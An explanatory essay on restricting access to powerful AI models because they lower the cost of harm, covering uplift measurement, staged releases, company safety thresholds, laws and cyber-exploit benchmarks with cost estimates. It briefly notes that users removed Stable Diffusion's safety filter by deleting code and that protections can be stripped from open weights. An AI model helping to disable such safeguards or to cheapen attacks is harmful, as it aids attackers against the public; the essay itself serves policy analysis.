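# Restricting powerful AI models because they lower the cost of causing harm

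## The argument and what it must show

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes keep a powerful model from the public, or let only selected people use it, because they fear what a malicious person could do with it. Governments have begun to impose their own limits. An access restriction is any measure that limits who can use a model or which of its abilities they can use.

One of the most common arguments for restricting access to powerful AI models is that they lower the cost of causing harm. The cost of a harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or making a biological weapon, includes the money, time, skill and materials it takes, and the risk of getting caught. If a capable model lowers that cost, more people may cause the harm, and so, the argument goes, someone should restrict the model.

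Policy writers and AI executives both make this argument. The Strategist's *Uncensored AI models pose an urgent risk to global security* (2025) claims that AI "lowers both the cost and threshold for malicious activity", so that people with little expertise can mount operations that once took a sophisticated group. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that most lone attackers are disturbed and unpredictable, and that the unskilled ones might gain the most from a tool that makes killing easier. Many versions of the argument therefore concern novices, meaning people with little or no training in the field that an attack requires.

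Powerful models are dual-use, meaning the same ability can serve legitimate and harmful ends. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes an example from chemistry. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a program that designs candidate drugs and normally penalises toxicity, and made it favour toxicity instead. After a few hours on a 2015 laptop, they had a list of more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some with a higher predicted lethality than known chemical weapons. The program has to recognise toxic molecules to avoid them, so it would be hard to remove the dangerous knowledge and keep the useful part. To turn the list into a weapon, someone would still have to make a molecule and deliver it, and MegaSyn made neither step easier. Steps like these, which still limit an attack after the others have become easy, are called bottlenecks.

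Much also depends on how a developer shares a model. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers used to turn a user's request into an answer. The developer can keep them on its own computers and let people send in requests, or it can publish them, which makes the model open-weight. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that anyone can download published weights, alter them and remove the protections, and that nobody can recall the copies. But not every novice can run every open-weight model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish releasing a model from making it accessible, and they estimate that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B required at least $200,000 worth of specialised chips in early 2025. Smaller models can run on a personal computer. A simple chat window may help an attacker with few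 technical skills more than the legal right to download a model.

### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Causing a given harm has a cost, and the cost holds back some people who would otherwise cause it.
2. More capable models lower that cost.
3. When the cost falls, more harm follows.
4. Restricting access to a model raises the cost again.
5. The harm that the restriction prevents outweighs what the restriction costs.

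Each premise can be false while the others are true, and if any is false for a particular model, the argument gives no reason to restrict that model. There may be other reasons to restrict it, such as a fear that it will act dangerously on its own. The premises are also matters of degree. A model that made an attack two percent cheaper would satisfy the second premise, but hardly anyone would restrict it for that reason. The sections below examine the premises in order.

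The first premise is that difficulty holds attackers back, and the history of biological weapons supports it. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, discusses Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried and failed to make such weapons. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and the relevant laboratory protocols, but could not turn a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax into a dangerous one. Sandbrink allows that the cult had other problems too, but the scientist's failure suggests that skill was a real part of the difficulty. The premise is less certain for cyberattacks. The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models…* (2026) that a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it likes with traditional techniques. If Saxe is right, difficulty is not what holds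 that team back, and making its work easier may change little.

Testing the second premise requires measuring uplift, which is how much better, faster or more cheaply someone does a harmful task with a model than without it. Sandbrink describes an exercise in which students with no scientific training spent an hour with chatbots and came away with the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and ideas for obtaining them. The exercise showed that the chatbots of 2023 would discuss the subject, but it did not measure uplift, because no comparison group tried the same task with only a search engine. Capability thresholds, the test results at which some developers promise to add protections, have the same problem whenever the test scores the model alone.

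*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early and influential statement of the worry, identifies two ways a lower cost could produce more harm. More people can carry out the attack, and those who already could can do so more often. Its main example is spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a personal message to trick a particular victim into giving up money or secrets. Writing such messages by hand is slow, and a program that writes them removes most of the labour. Sandbrink adds a third way, which involves no real fall in cost. If people merely believe that a model has made a laboratory feat achievable, more of them will try it, and one may succeed.

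A lower cost doesn't guarantee more harm. Every would-be attacker has some willingness to pay, meaning the time or money they will spend before giving up. If few people's limits are just below the old cost, a modest fall will lead few more people to attack. Defenders also get cheaper tools. Saxe points out that AI systems able to help with deceptive messages had been widely available for a few years by mid-2026, and that attackers had not "completely revolutionized their operations" with them. This is a practitioner's impression, not a count of attacks, and attacks could rise considerably without a revolution in how attackers operate. But it is the right sort of evidence, because the third premise is a prediction about what attackers do.

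The fourth premise depends on what else attackers can get. If anyone can download a second model that does the same job, restricting the first makes an attack only as difficult and expensive as it is with the second. In July 2026, Saxe put open-weight models a few months behind the best closed ones; Bengio and colleagues, writing in February, put the gap at less than a year. On either estimate, a restriction helps for only a limited time. Analysts use the term marginal risk for the risk that a model adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools, and a restriction can remove at most this added risk. The measure is sensible, but Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding an acceptably small risk to the one before, can add up to a large increase that nobody approved.

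Suppose the first four premises hold. The restriction may still do more damage than it prevents, since it falls on honest users as well. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) gives the example of virology: a developer that strips the subject out of a model may hinder a bioterrorist, and will also hinder students and the scientists who fight disease. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose a way to estimate it, by multiplying two ratios:

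(harm from misuse ÷ value of legitimate use) × (share of the misuse that the restriction stops ÷ share of the legitimate use that it stops)

The first ratio describes the model and the second describes the restriction. Their product is the harm prevented divided by the legitimate value lost, so a result above one favours restricting. The formula shows why people who agree on the facts about a model can still disagree about what to do. A restriction that blocks as much good use as bad can be worth having if the misuse is harmful enough, and a more precise one can be worth having even when the misuse is fairly minor. Anderljung and Hazell also mention the money it takes to run a restriction and its effects on freedom and privacy, but the formula leaves these out unless someone adds them. There is also no agreed way to put a number on the harm from an attack that has never happened.

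### More attackers or worse attacks

A model could make the world more dangerous by letting more people cause a harm that a few can already cause, or by making the worst possible harm worse. These are different claims, but people discussing AI risk often conflate them.

Sandbrink uses a grid to separate wider access to existing capabilities from an increase in the maximum possible harm. Without AI, most individuals cannot obtain dangerous biological agents, and only a small number of groups could do large-scale damage with them. Chatbots and similar language models mainly spread existing knowledge, so they let more people use existing capabilities. Biological design tools, which are programs that learn from biological data and propose new proteins or other agents, mainly help experts. They could increase the maximum harm, for instance by allowing a pathogen that both spreads more easily and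 kills more often than natural ones tend to. The last square of the grid combines the two effects, so that more people could cause this greater harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* makes much the same distinction between expanding existing threats and introducing new ones.

The argument from cost mainly concerns the wider circle of people who could become able to cause a harm. It applies to harms that somebody can already cause, because only then is there an existing cost for the model to lower. If nobody knows how to make a particular pathogen, there is no such cost, and the main concern at first would be well-equipped laboratories and states, which a check on ordinary customers might not hinder much. A restriction could still be justified in that case, but it would need a different argument and different evidence.

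The distinction between making existing harms easier to cause and making worse harms possible blurs over time. Sandbrink expected language models to make biological design tools easier to use, and perhaps to become the best design tools themselves. Once experts have made a worse harm possible, a later model can make that harm easier to cause.

### Ways to restrict access

The bluntest measure is to withhold a model from the public. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model discussed below.

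Vetted access is a less severe restriction, in which the developer gives the model, or its riskier abilities, only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a scheme in which security professionals can apply for one of three tiers of access. Those who qualify get advanced hacking abilities and fewer automatic blocks.

Most people encounter restrictions as safeguards: refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that block harmful use of a model otherwise open to anyone. Filters can also block harmless requests. Anderljung and Hazell report that in early 2023, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 rejected a request to show Joe Biden announcing a campaign in a funny hat because it might break the content policy. A filter processes only the request, which usually doesn't show what the person wants the answer for. For example, a thief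 and a network's own security staff could ask the same question about how to break into the network.

Keeping a model's weights private is also a restriction, and several other measures depend on it. Anthropic let people send requests to its Claude 4 model through a programming interface but kept the weights private. Users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator, switched off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. A company that runs the model on its own machines can repair a broken filter for all users at once or cut off a customer who abuses the model, but it loses both abilities once it publishes the weights.

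A developer can instead change the model itself by removing dangerous material from its training data. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the data for DALL-E 2 so that the model would be bad at producing them. This is especially useful for open-weight models, because people who download one can't recover what it never learned by deleting a few lines of code. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful examples from the data was ten times as effective as defences added afterwards at resisting attempts to retrain a model for harmful ends. They also note that removing data may weaken a model's useful abilities.

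Export licensing requires a company to get a government's permission before it supplies certain technology to foreigners. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and in June 2026 it used export-control powers against models themselves. Such rules usually restrict supply by nationality or destination, which is at best a rough guide to who means harm.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

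Many of these questions first came up over GPT-2, a model that now looks harmless. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned from 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text, which was enough to let it write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the full model for fear of malicious uses such as misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI was already reasoning about cost, writing that such technologies "are reducing the cost of generating fake content and waging disinformation campaigns".

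In February, OpenAI released only a reduced version of the model to the public, 8% of the size of the full one according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build the same model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field some time for discussion.

In May OpenAI named its approach "staged release". It would publish increasingly large versions of the model and pause after each to watch how people used it. It released a version with about 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August, when it said that malicious use of the new version could still change its plan to publish the full model. No such use came to light, and OpenAI published the full model in November.

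OpenAI published its findings with that last release. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the one released in May. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the full model, which is marginal-risk reasoning. The larger increase before it shows how such increments can add up. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could misuse GPT-2 by adapting it to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some talk about spam and phishing, but it conceded that it could not know of every threat.

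An absence of visible misuse during a restriction proves little, because a successful restriction would have the same result. The months after the November release are more informative. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, assessed how attackers had responded. It reported that professional threat analysts had seen no discernible change in the operations of the most skilled groups since GPT-2's release. The analysts thought language models might not be worth much investment to such groups, since nobody had convincingly shown that the models were much better than existing ways of producing text. Highly skilled groups do not discuss their work in public, so the analysts may have missed something. If their explanation is right, however, the argument's weak point is its second premise, because GPT-2 did not lower the cost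 of deception enough to matter. The fourth premise was also doubtful, since other developers had built larger language models before OpenAI released its own.

The analysts were understandably unimpressed. OpenAI itself reported that GPT-2 wrote reasonable samples about half the time on familiar subjects, did badly on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water. The computing to train it cost about $43,000 in 2019. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, spent about three hours and roughly $73 training a model that beat GPT-2 on a standard set of tests (quoted in Willison 2026).

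The argument returned in April 2026 with a far stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced that the cost, effort and expertise needed to find software flaws and write exploits for them had "all dropped dramatically". An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a flaw to gain unauthorised access, steal or cause damage. Anthropic kept the model off general release, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company gave it to large technology firms and roughly 40 other organisations for defensive work.

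## Stating which attacker, which harm and which cost

Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 concerned the cost of finding software flaws and writing exploits. These are steps in an attack, but an exploit harms nobody until someone uses it. To show that lowering the cost of these steps also lowers the cost of causing harm, anyone making this argument has to name an attacker, a harm and how that attacker would cause it.

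Nobody can test the claim that a model "lowers the cost of harm" unless it specifies the attacker, the harm and the cost, because otherwise almost any finding would fit. A chatbot that saves a student an hour of reading about viruses would fit, and so would a model that lets a gang shut down a hospital without hiring a programmer. A testable version might be that, with this model, a criminal group of five with no specialist in software flaws can break into a regional hospital through an unpatched server and lock its files for half of what the job would cost with other available tools. Researchers could work out from this version whom to recruit for a trial, what task to set them, and which tools to give the comparison group.

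### Attackers start from different places

How much a model helps an attacker depends on what the attacker already has. Suppose a model is good at finding software flaws and writing exploits. A novice who could not have attempted a break-in may now be able to try one. A criminal group that used to buy its exploits from other criminals saves the purchase price. A state intelligence agency already employs specialists and keeps a stock of exploits, so the model may save it only a negligible amount in salaries. A trial that found a large effect on novices would therefore be poor evidence about the agency, and a trial with professional hackers could miss the effect on novices.

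In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) sort attackers on a five-level scale of "operational capacity", from amateur attempts (OC1) to the top-priority operations of institutions with strong hacking abilities (OC5). They built nine models of particular kinds of cyberattack. One covers OC3 attackers who use ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Another covers OC4 attackers who disrupt infrastructure.

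In the nine models, AI did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones, or the reverse. This is probably because a weak attacker gains more skill from an AI model but still lacks the money, contacts and patience that the rest of an attack takes, while a strong attacker has all of these and can turn a small improvement into a lot of damage. So the example of the novice and the intelligence agency describes something that can happen, but a developer would still have to show that it does happen for a given AI model and attack.

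Murray and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can help an attacker: efficacy uplift (attacks succeed more often), volume uplift (the attacker launches more attacks) and target uplift (the attacker can go after larger, richer or better-defended victims). A state agency that can already break into nearly anything would gain little efficacy, but it might still use a model to run many more operations at once. An analyst who measured only success rates would miss this increase in volume.

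The method of attack matters because a model may make one way of causing a harm easier but not another. Murray and colleagues break each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' actions into fourteen tactics. They estimated that AI helped most with initial access (getting into a network), execution (running malicious code there) and impact (doing the damage), although its help varied a good deal within each tactic. AI might help less with an attack that depends mainly on staying hidden in a network for months.

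### Writing out the costs

Once the attacker, harm and route are fixed, the next step is to list the attack's costs. For ransomware, these include wages or the attackers' own time for getting into the network, spreading through it and negotiating with the victim. Attackers also pay for things such as stolen passwords, ready-made exploits and rented servers. Many get the ransomware itself from a criminal service provider, which takes a share of each ransom.

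These costs hold people back in different ways. An attacker has to pay wages and buy tools in advance, which keeps out people who have neither savings nor skills. The provider takes its share only after a victim has paid, so that share makes the crime less profitable but doesn't stop a poor attacker from starting. A model that could write good ransomware would let attackers do without the provider and keep the whole ransom, which might tempt existing criminals more than newcomers. The risk of arrest also holds people back, although it is hard to put a figure on.

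The following budget is invented and only illustrates the arithmetic. In it, the model's only effect is to cut the cost of writing the break-in code by 90%.

| Item | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the code to break in | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Other wages | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Passwords, tools and servers | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Provider's share of the ransom | $30,000 | $30,000 |
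| Total | $100,000 | $82,000 |

The model cut the cost of writing the code by 90%, but that step made up only 20% of the total, so the attack as a whole became 18% cheaper (0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18). Even if the model made the code free, the saving would be only 20%, because better code-writing would not reduce the other $80,000. In general, the percentage fall in the total cost is the step's share of that cost multiplied by the percentage cut in the step, so it can never exceed the step's share.

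A model can greatly reduce the cost of one step in an attack but only modestly reduce the cost of the whole attack, if that step is a small share of the total. A developer who reports the reduction for one step should therefore also estimate the reduction for the whole attack. The case for restriction is stronger when a model helps with steps that make up most of the cost. If those steps account for 90% of the total, cutting their cost by 90% reduces the total by 81%, to about a fifth of what it was. For this reason, AI systems that can carry out a whole operation are more worrying than those that help with only one part.

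Real lists of costs are much less certain than the invented one, because researchers have to piece them together from sources such as leaked messages, advertised prices and guesses about wages. This makes the estimated saving uncertain too. If the step could account for anywhere from 10% to 40% of the total cost, then making it 90% cheaper saves between 9% and 36% of the total. A saving of 9% might change nothing, while one of 36% might bring in many new attackers.

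A dollar total also hides which skills an attacker cannot buy. For a group that can hire a programmer, the $20,000 step is an ordinary expense. A loner who cannot program, knows no criminals and is afraid of being reported may have no way to get the code at any price. The model then helps that person more than an 18% saving suggests, because it removes the step that made the attack impossible. But if the same loner also has no idea how to collect a ransom without getting caught, the attack is still impossible even with the model. An analyst therefore needs a separate list of steps for each type of attacker, and must mark the ones that attacker can neither do nor buy.

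### From test scores to estimates of risk

A developer usually knows how its model scored on a test, but wants to know how much damage people might do with it. Murray and colleagues tried to connect the two. For each of their nine kinds of attack, they estimated how many attackers there are, how many times a year each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a successful attempt does. Combining these estimates gives the expected damage per year in dollars.

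The study started from a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI, based on threat intelligence, past cases and specialists' opinions. It then used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring models. Cybench consists of exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench is built around real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Estimators judged how each of the four quantities would change if attackers had a model able to solve tasks of a given difficulty, and gave a range for each answer. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew values from those ranges and combined each set. This method, known as Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of possible damage instead of a single figure.

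Nine cybersecurity experts made these judgements for one of the nine kinds of attack, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight, the team used language models to simulate experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. The models' probability estimates were close to the human experts', but their estimates of increases in other quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often much smaller. The models' estimates also had less uncertainty.

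The estimates implied that the AI systems of 2025 had raised the risk above the baseline for seven of the nine kinds of attack, and that a model able to do every benchmark task would raise it considerably further. Murray and colleagues nevertheless advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, and the disagreement among the human experts supports that advice. The experts' estimates varied far more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chance of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But the disagreement still matters, because the argument from cost is about the number of attackers. The experts also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the method is least reliable for the most capable models, which are the ones people want to restrict.

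The estimates still help people find where they disagree. Two experts who differ about whether to release a model may find that they agree on how much it improves an attacker's chances and disagree only about how many new people would try. Evidence about criminals' behaviour could help settle that narrower question.

### The objection that the argument proves too much

One objection to restricting models because they lower the cost of causing harm is that the same argument would justify restrictions hardly anyone accepts. Nearly every improvement in a general-purpose model lowers the cost of causing some harm. Better translation helps fraudsters who write to victims in a foreign language, and better programming helps people who write malicious software. If lowering the cost were enough to justify a restriction, developers would have to restrict every new model, and governments would have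 to restrict search engines and chemistry degrees.

This is a good objection to the short form of the argument. The five-premise version can withstand it, because the last premise requires the harm prevented to outweigh the restriction's downsides, and restricting a translation program would fail that test. But nobody can fully weigh these for every cost that every model lowers, so developers need some rule for deciding which cost reductions deserve attention.

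Developers usually set a threshold, disregarding ordinary falls in cost and acting only when a model could help cause a specified and very serious harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions that a risk must meet before the company tracks it most closely. It must be plausible that AI could cause the harm, and the relevant ability must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Finally, it must be "net new", meaning that without advanced AI it could not already be caused at that scale, by that attacker or for that cost. A slightly better translation model would fall far short of these conditions. Because the last condition includes cost, however, a harm can count as new when the only change is that it has become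 cheap to cause.

So a threshold answers the objection, but its success depends on the point of comparison. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Using a fixed date guards against the gradual build-up of small risks that Bengio and colleagues warn about. But as ordinary models improve, more of them will look dangerous compared with the tools of 2021, including some that anyone can download. If nearly all models cross the threshold, it no longer identifies the ones worth restricting, and the original objection applies again.

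Murray and colleagues object that developers who rely on thresholds typically do not estimate the risk itself, so they cannot tell how much their protections reduce it or whether the reduction is enough.

### What the companies' thresholds name

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are the most explicit about the attacker. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has one threshold for known types of weapon. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate degrees in science or engineering, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. A separate threshold covers new types of weapon, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The attacker there is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from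 leading universities. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace one of the few hundred or so specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. This is a nearly complete claim about cost, because it specifies the attacker, the harm and the bottleneck that the model removes.

The choice of attacker has changed over time. According to its version history, Anthropic (2026) added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop such weapons. In May 2026, it revised the threshold for new weapons to better match the threat it had in mind.

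Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, even though the company heavily restricts the use of its models for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes safeguards that block most cybersecurity work on its publicly available models. The policy deals only with catastrophic risks, and Anthropic has other rules for lesser ones, so outsiders cannot use the policy's thresholds to judge the restriction that security workers are most likely to encounter.

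OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. For biological and chemical weapons, the High threshold is meaningful help to "novice" actors, whom OpenAI defines as people with a basic relevant technical background. A trial on people with no scientific training, who fall below that definition, could therefore find no effect even if the model had reached the High threshold.

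The cyber thresholds describe the task but not the attacker. A model reaches High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical cyber level in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026.

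Not naming an attacker is reasonable at the Critical level, because a novice and an expert can get much the same attack out of a model that needs only a goal. The omission matters more at the High level, because people with different skills and contacts face different bottlenecks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with new laws, partly fills the gap. Its second tier for cyberattacks has nearly the same wording but specifies "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was also revising the older framework.

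In the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model crossed one of the cyber thresholds if it cut the overall cost or resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. That is demanding, because a tenfold cut removes 90% of the total, so the steps that the model makes cheaper would have to account for at least 90% of the original total. Version 3.0, from September 2025, replaced the factor of ten with a test of whether the model helps enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. That version's threshold for chemical, biological and similar weapons specifies attackers with low to medium resources.

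Meta has loosened the link it requires between a model and a harm. Its earlier framework applied if a model would "uniquely enable" one of a set of catastrophic scenarios, in which Meta distinguished high-skill from low-skill attackers. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it in April 2026, requires only that a model would "substantially contribute" to carrying one out. Under the old wording, a model that made an attack far cheaper might have escaped the threshold because the attack was already possible without it. The new wording can cover a fall in cost, but the general definition does not specify how large a fall or for whom.

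### What the laws name

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk mainly by the size of the harm: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident to which a model materially contributes. The model must also have done one of several things. One is to give "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a phrase that describes the quality of the help, not the skill of the person receiving it. Another is to carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. This clause may not cover a criminal who directs a model through a ransomware attack, although the argument from cost is about cheaper help for such criminals.

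New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and later amended it to follow California's law closely. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes these risks without such a figure. It covers models that significantly lower "the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increase the damage an attack can do. The first criterion is nearly identical to the argument from cost, but it doesn't specify which attackers or how much the barriers must fall.

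OpenAI uses two very different definitions of severe harm. Its governance framework, written to meet the Californian and European rules, uses the figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion. A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property would meet that definition but fall well short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in the company's Preparedness Framework.

| Threshold or definition | Attacker's skill | Attacker's money |
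|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Basic technical background | Not named |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Support from recent PhDs | Millions of dollars |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Basic relevant background | Not named |
| OpenAI, cyber, High and Critical | Not named | Not named |
| OpenAI, cyber, tier 2 | Not named | Only "small organizations" |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, biological and similar weapons | Not named | Low to medium resources |
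| Meta, general definition | Not named | Not named |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Not named | Not named |
| EU code of practice | Not named | Not named |

A threshold that names an attacker is still imprecise if it relies on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", which leave the size of the effect open. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve companies, using versions of Anthropic's and Meta's that have since been replaced. All twelve got less than 25% of the available marks for defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without measurable conditions. Such wording has legal consequences in California, where a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a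 violation. A company whose threshold is a "significant" fall in cost could easily argue that the fall was not significant.

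## Measuring the fall in the cost of cyberattacks

To show that a model has made an attack cheaper, a researcher needs to know what the attack costs with and without the model. Most tests of AI hacking report only how many tasks a model completed. A few recent tests report money or working time, and they are the best evidence so far on the argument's second premise, that more capable models lower the cost of causing harm.

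### Thefts from smart contracts

The most direct attempt to price an attack concerns smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency on a blockchain, a public ledger shared among many computers. Anyone can read a contract's code, and a thief who exploits a flaw can take the money at once. An exploit is worth the amount a thief could steal with it, whereas analysts have to guess the value of breaking into most other software.

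In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in research programmes run by Anthropic and the training organisation MATS, published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 smart contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. An AI agent, a model that can run commands and use tools by itself, gets a contract's code and one hour to write a working exploit on a simulated copy of the blockchain. Ten models, with eight tries at each contract, together exploited 207 of the 405, for $550.1 million in simulated funds.

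Those thefts were public, so a model might have learned about them in training. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked separately at contracts that thieves exploited after the models' training data ended. Together, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 exploited 19 of these, just over half, for up to $4.6 million. Two contracts account for 92% of that sum, and the other 17 for about $370,000, an average of about $22,000 each. Opus 4.5 got about $3.5 million of its $3.7 million from a single contract.

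In the study, the amount that the best models could steal doubled roughly every 1.3 months over a year, but this concentration makes the trend hard to interpret. With so few rich contracts in the set, the rate depends a lot on when a model first exploited one of them. Xiao and colleagues found that how much an exploit stole depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and hardly at all on how complex the code was.

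None of these sums is a profit, because the team had picked contracts that it knew to be flawed. A real thief has to pay to search the sound ones too. To estimate that cost, Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, all of them in use and with at least $1,000 available on exchanges. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 together. GPT-5 was the cheaper of the two to run, and its accounts look like this:

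| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Running the agent once on all 2,849 contracts | $3,476 |
| Cost per contract ($3,476 ÷ 2,849) | $1.22 |
| Cost per flaw found ($3,476 ÷ 2) | $1,738 |
| Average revenue per flaw ($3,694 ÷ 2) | $1,847 |
| Average profit per flaw | $109 |

The whole search made a profit of $218, or about eight cents per contract. One flaw was worth about $2,500 and the other about $1,200, so an agent that missed either would have lost money. Two flaws are also too few to show how often such searches succeed. The standard 95% confidence interval for the average number of flaws found per search of this size is 0.24 to 7.2, so the cost per flaw could be anywhere from about $480 to $14,000.

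The accounts also leave out wages and the cost of turning stolen cryptocurrency into spendable money without getting caught. An hour of a skilled programmer's time could use up most of the $218. Agents in the benchmark started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, far more than most thieves have, although some blockchain lenders offer very large loans that last for a single transaction.

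Xiao and colleagues expect the cost per flaw to fall sharply. Most of the $3,476 went on contracts where the agent found nothing, and a thief with better filters could skip many of them. Newer models also use less computing. Companies charge for models by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, and across four generations of Claude models the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70.2%. An exploit that once took 100 tokens would now take 29.8. If the price per token stays the same, a fixed budget therefore buys 100 ÷ 29.8, or about 3.4 times as many exploits, as it did some six months earlier. (A chart in the same study puts the fall at 65.8%, which would make it 2.9 times.)

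That calculation covers only successful exploits, but failures made up most of the cost of the search. If the cost of failures also fell by 70%, the same search would cost about $1,036, and the profit per flaw would rise from $109 to about $1,329. A cut of that size can therefore make a barely profitable attack twelve times as profitable.

Nobody measured what a person without AI would have spent to find the same two flaws. Four days after the agent found one of them, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. The study is therefore good evidence that an AI agent can steal cheaply, but weaker evidence of how much the cost of stealing has fallen. Smart contracts also suit the argument unusually well, because writing the exploit is most of the work of stealing from them. In the invented ransomware budget above, writing the code to break in was only a fifth of the cost.

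### Attacks on whole networks

Taking control of a company's computers usually requires a long series of steps, and an AI agent that can do each step may still fail to complete the whole series. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges to test whether agents can do so. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. The institute estimates that the attack would take human professionals 20 hours.

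Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test. The AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, so an attacker with a larger budget could probably have got further.

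The Decoder later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the first version. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, the institute's other range, which is built around industrial equipment. The first version had failed to complete it.

The institute gave the budget in tokens, which can be roughly converted to money. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, a study of the economics of software flaws, give the list price of Opus 4.6 as $5 per million tokens that the model reads and $25 per million that it writes. At those prices, 100 million tokens cost between $500 and $2,500. If Mythos Preview had cost the same per token and used its full budget every time, ten attempts with three successes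 would have cost roughly $1,700 to $8,300 per completed attack. Pesoli and colleagues put an expert's time at $100 to $250 an hour, so 20 hours would cost $2,000 to $5,000.

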